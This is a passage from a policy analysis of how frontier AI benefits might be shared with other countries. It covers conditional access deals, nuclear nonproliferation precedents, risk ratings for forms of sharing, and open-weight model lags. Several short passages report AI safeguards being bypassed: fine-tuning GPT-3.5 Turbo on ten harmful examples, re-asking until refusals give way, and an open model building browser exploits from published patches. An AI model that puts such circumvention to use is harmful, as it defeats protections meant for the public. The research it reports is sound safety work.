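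Another problem is that the countries that would join most readily are not the ones whose promises matter most. Malawi has no frontier developer, so it would give up almost nothing by promising to regulate frontier training. It would probably do so for a small benefit, but the promise would make the world hardly any safer. A Gulf state with enormous data centres has much more to promise, but it would give up more by complying and has better alternatives to a deal. A supplier that spends its budget purely to buy safety will therefore spend most of it on rich countries.

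### Will the supplier keep its word?

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state abandon its commitments and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Hosted access avoids this because the provider can cut off a state that breaks its commitments, but recipients may fear that the provider will cut them off even if they comply.

The fear is reasonable. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the users who lost it hadn't broken any commitment. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is closer to the kind of bargain proposed here. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

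Justen suggests several ways to make promises more believable. The United States could start keeping small commitments now, to build a record before it needs to make large ones. The parties could proceed in steps that either side can reverse, so that China, for instance, would halt a programme before dismantling it. They could also write the deal into a treaty, let an international body check the supplier as well as the recipient, or have an independent party hold valuable assets in escrow.

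Escrow can be worth a lot to a recipient that fears losing access. In the table, the offer is $6 million too low for a country facing a six-month lag and a 20% chance of withdrawal to join. If the country would receive $30 million whenever the supplier cut it off without a proven breach, the deposit would add $6 million to the offer's expected value and roughly close the gap. Someone other than the supplier would have to decide what counts as a breach.

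These methods may all fail late in the development of AI. Justen points out that a country with a decisive technological lead could break almost any promise with few consequences, so others might refuse to deal with it even if it meant to be honest. Forfeiting $30 million wouldn't deter a government whose AI had made it immune to retaliation. The most important promises, those about the gains from very advanced AI, are also the hardest to secure. Countries that want such promises should bargain early and prefer annual benefits to a large share of future gains.

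### The nuclear bargain

The AI proposals copy a bargain that states have tried for seventy years. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology with the world, an idea known as Atoms for Peace. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the technology and inspect its use. Its technical aid programme helps members in areas such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and nuclear power.

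The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the trade explicit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Under Article III, they accept inspections, and other parties may supply them with nuclear material only under safeguards. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge but, like Miotti's draft, names no amounts.

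India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed what can go wrong when a supplier shares technology based only on a promise. Canada had given India a research reactor, the United States had supplied heavy water for it, and India had agreed to use both only for peaceful purposes. India used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, then called the test a peaceful explosion. India hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA didn't inspect the reactor.

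Suppliers then tightened their conditions and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. In 1978 the United States began requiring inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992, so for 14 years a customer that disliked the American terms could look for another seller. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, a study of the IAEA's safeguards, finds no acceptable substitute for them short of some form of international ownership of the nuclear fuel cycle.

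The strictest version came in 2009, when the United Arab Emirates gave up the right to make its own nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. It now has four power reactors, built by a South Korean company. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, notes that Taiwan later accepted the same condition, but that a senior US official promptly distanced herself from the idea of a "Gold Standard". The Emirates' agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal.

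Suppliers have also made an exception to their rules for an important customer. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to allow inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had kept its nuclear weapons.

### Did civil nuclear aid spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, because people who learn to run a reactor learn some of what they need to build a bomb.

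Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical aid, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving aid on the fuel cycle (making and reprocessing reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is a problem for the bargain, because the aid is part of what states get for renouncing the bomb. But governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, which may explain some of the link.

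Miller (2017) studied power reactors in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether each country had a reactor and whether it began to pursue weapons.

| Countries compared | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
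| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

The 0.51% comes from only about four cases, so the last two rows are weak evidence against nuclear energy. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a reactor. When Miller accounted for this, the odds were 40% higher for countries with reactors, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could miss a real effect.

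Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons, those with nuclear energy programmes weren't much more likely to succeed either. Four of the nine with an energy programme built a weapon, compared with three of the eight without one.

One of the two reasons Miller suggests is that reactors attract attention, which makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide. American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes in about 15% of its assessments of countries with reactors, against 52% for countries without them. The scrutiny also caused false alarms. Analysts overestimated weapons programmes 48% of the time when a country had reactors and 15% when it didn't.

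Reactors also make a country dependent on foreign fuel. In 1977, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea it would get no reactors unless it gave up a plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because both also depended on American military protection, which Washington threatened to reduce.

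The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. They could learn a good deal without depending on anyone for fuel. Most of Miller's countries needed regular fuel deliveries. A country keeps its know-how after it quarrels with its supplier, but it can't run a reactor without fuel. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons.

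Miller's evidence seems more relevant to conditional sharing, since it concerns a benefit that a supplier can stop. But none of these studies compares aid with strict conditions to aid with none. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that suppliers gave nuclear help mainly to support their alliances and strategic interests, and found very little sign that they were trying to prevent proliferation, so much of the record shows the effects of aid given to allies and strategic partners.

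Conditions also failed to stop determined states. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while running nuclear energy programmes, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons without a working energy programme, which let them avoid much of the scrutiny.

### How AI differs from reactor fuel

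The most important difference is that a copied model never runs out, whereas a power reactor needs new fuel every year or two. A country that received the weights could leave the agreement the next day and lose only future versions. Hosted access is more like fuel, and so are chips to some extent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly outclass them. Their supply is also more concentrated. Each sensitive item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 makers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. Still, an expelled country's existing chips would keep working, so it would fall behind gradually rather than losing its AI capability at once.

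**Verification** is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but they can't easily tell what a data centre is training without reading private data. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its standard system of inspections. The proposed AI agency would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then add remote checks on chips, followed by visits. O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether monitoring can work at an acceptable cost, particularly against a rich state that wants to cheat.

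Another obstacle is that private companies own today's frontier models, so a government would have to buy access for its partners or compel the companies to provide it. In 1953, by contrast, the US government owned all the enriched uranium in the country and could give some away. The Collaborative would need contracts with developers that outlasted changes of company management and of government.

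Private ownership also weakens the bargain because companies already sell most of their models to almost anyone who pays. A country that can buy access worth $100 million for $30 million has no reason to accept conditions for the same access at the same price. If the supplier offers the access free in return for safety commitments, the country gains only the $30 million it would have spent. Conditional sharing can therefore use only discounts, cash, or things that aren't generally on sale, such as restricted models and chips.

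*Chips for Peace* probably works best if private firms do most frontier development because, in O'Keefe's view, governments find it easier to regulate companies than themselves. If governments take over the work for military reasons, each would have to police its own most secret project. Even a government that only regulates may go easy on its national champion.

A rival seller makes it harder to trade access for safety commitments. Nuclear suppliers formed their group partly because they worried that competition would lead each of them to relax its conditions. O'Keefe expects *Chips for Peace* to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. If China stays outside the agreement, every demand the United States adds makes the Chinese offer more attractive.

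### Is a conditional offer a threat?

Wiaterek and Snoeij see benefit sharing as another form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China. They worry that an approach built around American strategy would further concentrate power and leave other countries choosing which of the two to depend on. A stronger objection is that the offers are coercive, because a country that needs AI for its hospitals and can get the best systems from only one source may not feel that it has a choice.

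People often accept offers they badly need, and most of those offers aren't coercive. Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that the difference between an offer and a threat depends on what would otherwise have happened. A proposal is an offer if accepting it makes you better off than you would otherwise have been, and a threat if refusing it makes you worse off. Cheap access to a model that a country never had is an offer. Stopping a country from buying chips that it could buy last month, then promising to restore access if it signs, is a threat.

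The country in the earlier example values open weights at $71 million and the deal at $65 million. The supplier could get it to sign by adding $10 million in cash, which would leave the country with $75 million. The supplier could also get it to sign by restricting the chips needed to run open weights, so that the weights were worth only $61 million. The country would then end up with $65 million, which is less than it had before the deal was proposed. The participation condition holds in both cases, so a government's signature doesn't show that the deal was good for it.

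*Chips for Peace* includes both methods, since members gain benefits and outsiders lose access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that critics may see an unfair divide between those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. It replies that American export controls already exist and will probably stay, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That gives those countries a practical reason to sign, but it doesn't answer the charge of coercion, because the United States imposed the restriction it would be offering to lift.

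The objection is strongest if developers or frontier states already owe the world a share of the benefits. Demanding safety commitments in exchange for that share would be like withholding wages until staff agree to work weekends. If any of the arguments for such a debt succeed, suppliers should provide what they owe unconditionally and bargain only with what they offer beyond it.

Conditions on access are easier to defend when they address a danger in the thing being shared than when they serve the supplier's other interests. By this test, a supplier may require a data centre to protect model weights from theft. American policy proposals often go further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for "smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) supported secure data centres in the Gulf, with measures to ensure that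 the host countries don't overtake the American lead in compute. That condition has some connection to safety, because a closer race might be more dangerous, but it also protects the supplier's own advantage.

Suppliers could answer much of the complaint by accepting the same inspections and safety rules as everyone else. *Chips for Peace* requires every member to regulate its own developers. Recipients still have reason to be cautious about such commitments, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate towards disarmament and all still have nuclear weapons.

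Letting recipients write some of the terms would also help. O'Keefe wants them "in the driver's seat" when members decide what the benefits should be. Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer that a country with bargaining power, such as India, seek deals that include the means to develop frontier systems at home. Suppliers would resist that demand most, because a country that can build its own systems is much harder to hold to its promises.

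Even a fair agreement could punish people who had no part in breaking it. If a government let smugglers resell restricted chips and the supplier cut the country off, the hospital network would lose its software repairs. An agreement could exempt hospitals, as many sanctions exempt medicine, but then the country would lose less if expelled and be more tempted to cheat. In the example with open weights a year behind, exempting half of the benefit would double the detection rate needed to deter cheating, from 30% to 60%.

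## Which forms of sharing add the least risk?

Suppliers have little reason to attach safety conditions to a benefit that nobody can misuse. A country that lets smugglers resell restricted chips may deserve to lose access to a hacking model, but cutting off its crop-disease app would not make anyone safer. Suppliers can share low-risk benefits like the app without waiting for a treaty.

### Seven forms compared

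The table rates seven forms of sharing from the three channels. The ratings are rough judgements. "Added misuse risk" means the risk of harm beyond what people could already cause with tools available elsewhere.

| Form | Added misuse risk | Can the giver withdraw it? | Independence for recipients | What recipients need first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Very low | Only future payments | High, except over AI itself | A way to receive and audit payments |
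| Finished applications | Very low to low | Yes, unless they run on the user's device | Usually low | A phone, and often a connection |
| Filtered hosted access | Low | Yes | Low | Electricity, internet, basic skills |
| Vetted access to dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Yes | Low | All of that, plus security specialists |
| Fine-tuning rights | Moderate | Yes, if hosted | Medium | Internet, engineers, local data |
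| Compute | Low in small amounts, high in very large ones | Cloud time yes, chips no | Medium for cloud time, high for chips | Engineers, plus reliable power for chips |
| Open weights | Very low to very high, depending on the model | No | High | Chips or a cloud account, engineers |

Cash gets the lowest risk rating because an extra $1 million doesn't let a ministry do anything with AI that it couldn't already afford. Officials may steal the money, but all aid carries that risk.

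A finished application is hard to misuse because it only does a narrow task. A crop app, for example, only answers questions about crops. Dennis and colleagues list applications for development and basic digital infrastructure among the promising, low-risk options that donors could fund immediately. Filtered hosted access is a little riskier because people sometimes get around the filters, though the provider can then close their accounts. Its main limitation is that it only reaches people with internet access. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of the region's city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12% of rural people.

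Vetted access is riskier per user because the model will help with attacks and some applicants may be fronts for criminals. Its overall risk is still only moderate because there are few users and the provider monitors them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the user's own examples, such as medical notes in Chichewa. It can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got around the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. They found that even harmless examples could weaken safeguards somewhat. A host can inspect the examples and test the new version before anyone uses it, so hosted fine-tuning is much safer than fine-tuning a downloaded model. But the recipient loses the adapted model if the host retires the original model.

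The risk of sharing compute is hard to rate because it depends on the amount, which can range from one hospital server to a cluster that could train a model to compete with those of the frontier developers. Donors can withdraw cloud access but not chips they have given away.

The more independence a form of sharing gives recipients, the less power givers usually have to withdraw it if it is misused. This adds little risk with cash paid in advance or an application that runs entirely on the user's phone, because both are very hard to misuse even though nobody can withdraw them.

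### What open weights offer

Open weights are the most generous form of sharing AI, because recipients get the whole model, free and permanently. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, but its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that users pay only for computing, an advantage in addition to the privacy and control described earlier.

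Some people already benefit in ways a hosted service couldn't easily match. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model runs on the phone. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that used state-funded supercomputers to build a national model, then published the weights, data and code.

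Open models have spread because they are good and cheap. According to Mozilla, the four best models on one index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. AISI ran a long simulated attack with several models. It cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models didn't always get as far, but the difference in price matters both to a hospital that wants to test its defences every week and to an attacker.

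The best open models are still expensive to run independently. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes, most of the memory of eight H100 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $320,000. But smaller models are often enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

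### How far behind are they?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared the best open models with the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so anyone who relies on open weights will sometimes be further behind than the release-day figure suggests.

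Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at about twice Raschka's figure for Kimi. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on their index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Claude Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report this comparison in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for the previous generation of open models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

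These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models.

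### How much danger do they add?

Open models have few working safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could help with weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

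The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment on browser security. Software developers often publish the code for a repair before the repaired version reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such repairs for Firefox. Working alone, the model built attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, which would previously have taken a skilled human a lot of time. Anyone who visited a malicious page with one of those versions could have had files stolen from their computer. The researchers worked offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

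In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the criminal must also get victims to visit a malicious page. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open model in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. One month is a short time to judge the risk of a model that cannot be withdrawn after release.

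The evidence from biology is more reassuring but older. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they tried laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

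| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew and maintained human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances, not changing them, or more than doubling them.

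So few people finished that the trial was too small to give a firmer answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and studied novices rather than trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Most importantly, the participants used models that are now out of date. Even an open model ten months behind today's frontier would be ahead of all of them. Hong and colleagues say that the result isn't an estimate of the worst case.

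Uncertain evidence about a model's risks is a bigger problem for open weights than for hosted models, because a mistake lasts longer. Suppose a model turns out to cause $100 million of damage a month. A host that notices after two months can withdraw it, which limits the damage to $200 million. If the weights are public, the damage continues until defences can stop it, say after two years, and reaches $2.4 billion. Open release therefore adds $2.2 billion of damage if the model is harmful. If it is also worth $220 million more to users than hosting, the developer should release the weights only if the chance that the model is harmful is below 10%.

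That changes if attackers can already download an equally capable model, because most of the damage will happen anyway. If the new release adds only a tenth of the extra harm, it breaks even in this example, even if the danger is certain. So the first open model with a dangerous ability deserves far more caution than the fifth. The models have to be compared on the dangerous ability itself, because a closed model from early September that an open model matches in general ability may still be months ahead of any open model at hacking.

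### Would releasing models after a fixed delay work?

As a compromise, developers could sell a model as a hosted service first and publish its weights after a fixed period, such as a year. Drug patents work in a similar way, since other companies can make cheap copies once the patent expires. Latecomers could plan for the release date, then download the model without applying to anyone and keep it. The delay would give the developer time to earn back its costs and defenders time to repair software.

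A one-year rule would add little to what people can already download. If every American developer had adopted it, the newest models released under it in December 2026 would date from December 2025, but anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a model from September 2026. The rule would mainly help if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. The delay would have to be under about three months to improve on the general ability of the models already available, and under six or seven months to improve on their hacking ability. A delay short enough to improve on their hacking ability would also give attackers a better tool than any they can download now.

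For some uses, an old model is nearly as good as a new one. Tutoring ten-year-olds in maths doesn't require the latest model, and neither does translating farming advice. For other uses, a delay of months does harm. A call centre that loses its contracts to a competitor with a better model won't get them back when that model becomes free, and a vaccine designed after an epidemic has peaked saves few people.

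Security is the clearest example. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in hospital software, an equally good open model appears six months later, and the hospital network needs two months to put any new tool to use. Large companies with vetted access to the closed model start repairs in month 0, and attackers get the open model in month 6. The hospital network is then exposed until month 8 if it uses the open model, or until month 14 if it waits for the closed model's weights under a rule requiring their release after one year. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, but only defenders with access to the closed models can use it fully.

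A fixed release date also doesn't account for how long a danger lasts. Software flaws become less useful to attackers as people install patches, so a hacking model may be much less dangerous after a year. A model that helps design a pathogen would stay dangerous until there were better vaccines or stricter checks on who could order the materials. Developers could instead promise to release the weights after a year unless an outside tester finds that a specific danger remains, with another review every six months.

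Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety for a delay. Z.ai published the weights within weeks, and Ament and colleagues used the model to attack Firefox. The delay may have let some defenders prepare, but it didn't make the model safe.

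Giving weights early to a few trusted institutions in poor countries would be risky too. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights a week later (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Hosted access is a safer way to help those institutions during the delay.

### Share the protection first

Seger and colleagues suggest that a designated user could run a risky system on behalf of everyone else. For example, someone could use an AI model that designs drugs to find poisons. Only pharmaceutical researchers gain much from using the model directly, but everyone can benefit from the drugs. The same approach can work for other dangerous abilities if recipients get the resulting protection before attackers get the tool.

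**Patched software** is the most urgent benefit to share. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as accepting that nobody can now keep AI's hacking abilities from attackers. If so, withholding models can only delay attackers, and the delay does little for a hospital whose software isn't repaired in the meantime. A vetted team could look for flaws in the software that poor countries' hospitals use, including programs written by local contractors, and send the repairs directly to whoever maintains it.

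The Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can help attackers more than users if it takes weeks to install. Developers should deliver the update before publishing the details wherever possible, and donors should pay for someone to install it.

Sharing vaccines is safer still, because a country can receive doses of a vaccine that AI helped to design without access to the model. The country still needs refrigerators, health workers and a fair place in the queue, which the pathogen negotiations are meant to secure.

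**Screening** means checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers this free to suppliers and encrypts the orders so it can't read them. Helping a small supplier in a poor country screen orders costs little and protects other countries too, since a pathogen made there could spread. An attacker could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen, so the benefit grows as more suppliers screen.

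Protection is the best thing to share first when attackers are likely to get a dangerous ability within months, but it doesn't give recipients everything they want. A hospital that receives software repairs learns little about finding flaws, and it depends on someone abroad to decide which of its programs to check.

### What could $10 million a year buy?

Suppose a low-income country of 20 million people receives $10 million a year, or 50 cents per person. If it spent all the money on chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, it could cover about 42,000 people, or 0.2% of the population. One year's money would instead buy 250 chips at $40,000 each, but few people would be able to use them. A mixed package would reach more people. Some of the unit costs below come from cases described earlier, but those for staff, clinics and hospital security are assumptions.

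| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power and internet for rural clinics | 500 clinics at $6,000 | $3.0 million |
| Maths tutor by text message | 400,000 pupils at $5 | $2.0 million |
| Backups and updates for public hospitals | 100 hospitals at $10,000 | $1.0 million |
| National security team | 20 staff at $25,000 | $0.5 million |
| Vetted model for that team | Fixed allowance | $0.5 million |
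| Filtered chatbot for nurses, teachers and officials | 5,000 accounts at $240 | $1.2 million |
| Server for open models | Eight chips at $40,000, plus $180,000 for engineers and power | $0.5 million |
| Cash reserve | Government's choice | $1.3 million |
| Total | | $10.0 million |

Power and internet come first because most of the other items are useless without them. The tutor, modelled on Ghana's Rori, reaches the most people directly. Only the security team's model involves a dangerous capability, and a single approved account would serve every public hospital.

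After the first year, the $320,000 spent on chips could pay for adapting an open model to local languages. A country with better internet access could spend less on clinics and more on fine-tuning. The government should also be free to drop any item that works badly. If the tutor doesn't improve test scores, for instance, the government could spend the $2 million on textbooks instead.

### Doesn't this leave recipients dependent?

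People who want technological self-determination could object that this package is aid that others can withdraw. Donors can stop paying, and foreign companies can raise prices, change their models or leave. The recipient country's engineers learn to use other people's systems instead of building their own. A government that depends on them may hesitate to criticise the donor or regulate the company. On this view, the low-risk forms of sharing look safe mainly to suppliers, because recipients bear most of the risk.

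The objection is right about some of the package. If every foreign AI company withdrew its services, the country would lose the chatbot accounts, the security team's model and possibly the tutor, which together make up 37% of the budget. A small open model on the country's own server could probably run the tutor, which would reduce the loss to 17%. The clinics would still have power, and the security team would still have its staff and a weaker open model.

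Donors could also make recipients much less dependent on their goodwill. Suppliers need to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but donors have no such safety reason to keep control of their money. A donor could pay $200 million into an independent fund, which would provide $10 million a year if it paid out 5% annually. The recipient government would then not lose funding for its clinics if it offended the donor.

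Open weights don't bring full independence either. A country that runs Kimi on Nvidia chips still relies on a Chinese developer for new versions and an American company for new hardware. It can keep using what it already has, which is enough for schools and tax offices that don't need the newest model. For the few abilities that could do serious harm abroad, some dependence is reasonable because it lets the supplier stop misuse, provided that recipients get the resulting protection on time.
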